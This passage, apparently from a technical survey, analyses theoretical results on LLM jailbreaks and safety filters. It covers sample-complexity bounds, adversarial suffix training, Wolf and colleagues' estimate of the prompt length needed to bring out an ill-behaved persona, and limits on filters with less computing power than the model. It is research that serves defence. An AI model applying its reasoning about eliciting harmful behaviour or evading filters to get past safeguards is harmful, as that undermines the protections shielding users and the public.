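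The paper doesn't specify the constant factor, so the formula gives only orders of magnitude. Llama-2-7B has about seven billion parameters, 32 layers and inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. With a constant of 1, its VC dimension would be about 10¹³. To train it as a safety filter with a robust risk of at most 5%, Montasser's theorem would require about 2 × 10¹⁴ labelled prompts, or 25,000 for every person on Earth, even if the class contains a perfect filter. If no filter in the class is perfect, Montasser and colleagues' bound for committed attackers is about 4 × 10¹⁵ prompts.

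The bound for ordinary learning already requires nearly all of these examples, because covering every 20-token suffix adds only about 312 to a VC dimension of 10¹³.

A simpler counting argument gives a smaller number. If a computer stores each parameter in 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16W) different networks. A network with a robust risk above ε is robustly correct on m random prompts with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Summing over all networks shows that about 16W·ln 2/ε prompts are enough for RERM when a perfect network exists. For seven billion parameters and a risk of 5%, this is about 1.6 trillion prompts. This argument applies to any architecture, whereas the June 2026 bound assumes "hard" attention, where each head reads only the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions, and the best known bound on their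 VC dimension grows like a power of T.

Bounds this large give almost no information about real filters. With a million labelled prompts, the bound on the risk is far above 100%. No filter's risk can exceed 100%, so the bound doesn't separate good filters from bad ones or show that a million prompts are too few. The theorems have to hold for the least favorable distribution of prompts, and real prompts may be much easier. The DistilBERT filter that Kumar and colleagues tested has about 66 million parameters, and the formula gives it a VC dimension of about 14 billion. Yet it detected all 120 held-out requests after training on at most 400 harmful ones. Neither this result nor the theorem shows that the filter would withstand an attacker.

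*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* also covers models that write T′ tokens before their final answer. The bound then contains log((T + T′)W), so writing another 4,096 tokens raises it by only about 2%. But each training example must include the full text that leads to the answer, and some network in the class must reproduce every token of it. Only errors in the final token count, and the setup includes no attacker. This setup suits arithmetic better than refusals, which can have thousands of acceptable wordings.

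Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, use a PAC-Bayesian bound, which depends on how far training moves a probability distribution over models from its starting point. If this distance, measured as a KL divergence, equals the number of parameters, a model with seven billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion prompts to bring the bound down to 5%. These prompts come from ordinary training text, so nobody has to label them. However, the bound concerns how closely the model imitates that text on average, and accurate imitation includes imitating the harmful parts. The bound is also weaker for rare topics. If 1% of the training prompts concern harmful topics, the bound on average mismatch for those prompts is 100 times the overall bound.

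### Training on short suffixes

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model trained against short suffixes can resist longer ones. Its theorem concerns a much simpler task than conversation. The prompt contains N examples of an unknown linear rule y = w·x, followed by a new x, and a single attention layer without softmax has to predict the new y.

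The attacker appends M more examples and moves the x in each by a distance of up to ε, without changing its y. The loss is half the squared prediction error under the worst such change. If training uses M_train altered examples and the attacker uses M_test, the expected loss is at most of order

d + d²/N + N²·M_test²/M_train⁴,

where d is the number of entries in x. The last term stays the same if M_test grows with the square of M_train. For example, if a developer doubles the training length from 20 to 40, the attacker's suffix can grow from 120 to 480 before this term increases.

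The theorem assumes that both suffix lengths are at most of order N, so the suffix can't be far longer than the original prompt. It also assumes that ε is of order √d, which is about the typical length of x, so the attacker can change each example almost completely. Training starts from specific small weights, runs for an unlimited time, and minimizes an upper bound on the loss under attack instead of the loss itself.

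Short training keeps the last term from growing, but the term stays much higher than with long training. For N = 100 and M_test = 100, it is 10,000 if M_train is 10, and 1 if M_train is 100. The bound is also weak in absolute terms. Let V be the average of y². In its exact form, the bound is always above 2V, but a model that ignores the prompt and always answers 0 has a loss of V/2, whatever the attacker does. The theorem therefore shows how the bound changes with the two lengths, but doesn't prove that the trained model is any better than one that always answers 0.

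The experiments give more direct evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five language models of seven or eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests followed by suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models on 100 requests, using suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the attacks' success rates by at least 30% in every setting, including for suffixes six times as long. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. The models' answers to ordinary requests got somewhat worse.

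The success rate of the attack program used in training had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test/M_train in all five models. Results for four other programs were mixed, and for Llama-3-8B none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Fu and colleagues explain that two of these programs almost always failed after training, which left little variation to measure. Any rule under which longer attack suffixes help the attacker and longer training suffixes help the defender could also produce these correlations, so they are not specific evidence for the square root.

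Protection against attacks that don't use suffixes was uneven. In one such attack, PAIR, another language model rewrites the request. Its success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training with 50-token ones. The success rate of another attack, DeepInception, fell from 76% to zero after training with 20-token suffixes.

### How a prompt can bring out a rare behavior

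The assumption about suffix length excludes very long prompts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, let the prompt be as long as necessary and argue that some prompt then always works. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊). The probability of any text s is

P(s) = α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s),

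where α is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component. When the model continues a prompt s, Bayes' rule changes the weights. The odds of the ill-behaved component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore makes the model continue as P₋ would. The natural logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) measures the prompt's evidence for P₋ over P₊ in nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.718.

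Suppose α is one in a million and each token supplies 0.5 nats. The starting odds are 1 to 999,999, so the prompt needs ln(999,999), or about 13.8 nats, to reach even odds, which takes 28 tokens.

| Starting weight of the ill-behaved component | Tokens to reach even odds | Tokens to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 | 37 |
| 10⁻¹² | 56 | 65 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 461 | 470 |

Making the harmful behavior a million times rarer only doubles the length needed for even odds, because that length depends on the logarithm of α.

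Wolf and colleagues' theorem measures behavior with a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It makes two assumptions about the components:

- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence supplies on average more than β nats of evidence for P₋ over P₊, however long the text already is.

Some prompt of about (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β sentences then brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Such a prompt exists because random text of n sentences from P₋ supplies more than βn nats of evidence on average, and at least one text must supply at least the average amount. Under a further assumption about how much the evidence varies, most texts from P₋ work if they are long enough.

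Common safeguards force an attacker to use a longer prompt but don't rule out an attack. If the system generates n replies and returns the best-behaved one, the prompt needs an extra ln(n)/β sentences. At 0.5 nats per token, choosing from 1,000 replies adds about 14 tokens. A developer's opening instructions add an amount roughly proportional to their own length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's earlier well-behaved replies.

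Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. In their main experiment, P₊ was the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and P₋ was a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. They found a β of about 20 nats per sentence. Across their experiments, β ranged from 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) from 18 to 30. At 20 tokens per sentence, these values of β are 0.25 to 1 nat per token, so the 0.5 in the earlier example is realistic. The chat model's behavior changed after about three sentences of text from the disagreeable copy, close to the length their formula predicts. The default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

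### Do the assumptions hold for real models?

Wolf and colleagues describe their result as applying to any behavior that a model has some probability of showing. The theorem also requires the model to have a component that keeps misbehaving and has a fixed starting weight α above zero, so it covers consistent personas but not occasional slips. Suppose each reply of a model is harmful with probability one in a million, independently of everything before it. No prompt can raise this probability. A component that keeps misbehaving would have a starting weight of at most about 10⁻⁶ for one reply, 10⁻¹² for two and so on, so no fixed α above zero works for all lengths.

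Training text contains consistent personas, since the same person or website often writes many sentences in the same style. Wolf and colleagues found that the internal states of Llama models form separate clusters for good and bad examples of a behavior, which is consistent with the mixture assumption but doesn't prove it. Safety training could make a model treat harmful text from a user as a reason to refuse instead of as a clue to its own character, though the chat model in the experiment had not learned to do this reliably. But that experiment concerned a personality trait, and the theorem covers only the next sentence. A rude sentence is much easier to obtain than correct, detailed instructions for something dangerous.

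The assumption of steady evidence also matters. Suppose the first token supplies 0.5 nats and each later token supplies 5% less than the one before. Even an infinitely long prompt supplies only 0.5/0.05 = 10 nats, so if the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million, its weight never exceeds about 2%. If the decline is 2% per token, the total is 25 nats, and a long enough prompt succeeds. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to evidence that declines slowly with length, but not to evidence whose total has such a low limit.

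The theorem places no restrictions on the prompt. Limiting prompts to fewer than 28 tokens would block the attack but make most models useless. Filtering is more practical, since the prompts in the proof are long runs of ill-behaved text, which a filter might recognize. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a disguised prompt would work.

Finally, the theorem applies only if nothing but the prompt changes the model's behavior. It does not cover a system that ends suspicious conversations or a developer who retrains the model after an attack. It also does not cover methods that adjust the model's internal states while it writes, which is why Wolf and colleagues recommend research on them.

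They also conjecture that ordinary safety training may partly defeat itself by making the ill-behaved component rarer but easier to distinguish. In their experiments, β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the original one. If training lowered α from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹² and raised β fivefold, the prompt needed for even odds would be only about 20% longer.

### The statistical version

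Su and colleagues argue, without dividing the model into personas, that jailbreaks are unavoidable. They split each prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. For a harmful concept, the model has n possible replies, H of them harmful, and assigns a probability to each. The attack succeeds if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least p.

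The theorem assumes that safety training leaves the harmful replies among the possible ones. It also assumes that the attacker can find a query that moves the list of probabilities a distance ε towards the harmful region. For a model drawn at random from the possible results of training, the attacker then succeeds with probability at least

1 − γₛ·(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))),

where a is approximately (H − 1 − (n − 1)p)/√((n − 1)p(1 − p)). The factor γₛ describes how strongly training concentrates models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach. It is the highest density of models there, compared with an even spread over all possible lists.

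Suppose there are 10,001 possible replies, 101 of them harmful, and p is 1%. Then a is 0, and for ε = 0.02 the argument of Φ is 2. The attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − 0.023·γₛ, which is 97.7% if training spreads the models evenly (γₛ = 1). But the bound falls to zero when γₛ reaches 44.

A concentration of 44 is very little when there are 10,000 dimensions. Shrinking the region that contains the models by 0.04% in every direction is enough to produce it, because 0.9996^10,000 is less than 1/44. Safety training is supposed to produce this kind of concentration, so the theorem doesn't show that jailbreaks remain after successful training. The theorem also assumes that an attacker can move the output, and much of the practical question is whether an attacker can.

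Su and colleagues also used their argument to change safety training. Standard training penalizes a model for moving too far from its earlier version, which helps keep harmful replies possible. For harmful requests, they instead penalize the model for moving too far from the earlier version's reply to a safer form of the request. In HarmBench tests with 11 attacks, this lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0%. The model scored 6.6 for helpfulness, compared with 6.8 after standard training. These results support the method, but they don't show whether jailbreaks are unavoidable.

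### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, any prompt filter with far less computing power than the model must either miss some harmful prompts or block many harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions.

The theorem concerns specially built models, so a small filter may still work well for an ordinary one. It also doesn't rule out a filter that catches most harmful prompts, or all those within a limited class of transformations. Erase-and-check, for example, is only guaranteed to recognize altered versions of requests that its filter already flags. A defender can use a filter as powerful as the model, though Ball and colleagues point out that someone then has to make sure the filter itself is safe. A defender can also examine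 the model's internal states, which the filters in the theorem can't do.

A defender can also check the model's replies. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for these output filters, but only where judging whether a reply is harmful is computationally hard. An output filter is easy to build when harmful replies are easy to recognize.

### What counts as a harmful reply

All these results require a definition of harm. Wolf and colleagues assign a score to each sentence. Su and colleagues divide replies into harmful and safe ones, though they acknowledge that harm depends on culture, law and social norms. Ball and colleagues use a "harmfulness oracle", a function that gives the true amount of harm but is unavailable to both the model and the filter. None of these definitions accounts for who is asking, although a chemistry answer that is appropriate for a safety inspector may be dangerous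 if given to someone else.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, define an attack as a transformation T of a harmful prompt x. A judge J reads the model's reply together with the original prompt and returns 1 if the reply fulfills the original harmful intent, and 0 otherwise. If M is the model, the committed risk becomes

sup over T in 𝒯 of E[J(M(T(x)), x)].

This definition avoids one problem with label preservation. A suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger no longer counts as a successful attack, because the reply doesn't fulfill the original request.

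The judge can also make mistakes, and searching for the worst case tends to find them. Suppose a perfectly safe model faces a judge that wrongly flags 1% of its replies, with independent errors. If a tester tries 100 altered versions of each request and counts the request as broken when the judge flags at least one reply, the measured attack success rate is about 63%. A judge that misses harmful replies makes the measured rate too low. Judging one reply at a time also misses attacks that split a request into several harmless-looking questions whose answers are harmful only when combined.

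Su and colleagues make label preservation true by definition. They assume that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, and they count any wording that changes the possible replies as part of the concept. In "Explain how to build a bomb shelter", the concept must therefore be "bomb shelter", not "bomb" with "shelter" as extra wording. A person can see this easily, but the theory doesn't include a procedure for separating the concept from the rest of an arbitrary prompt. Without one, nobody can write down the transformation class of all rewordings that preserve a request's meaning, or check whether a particular attack belongs to it.
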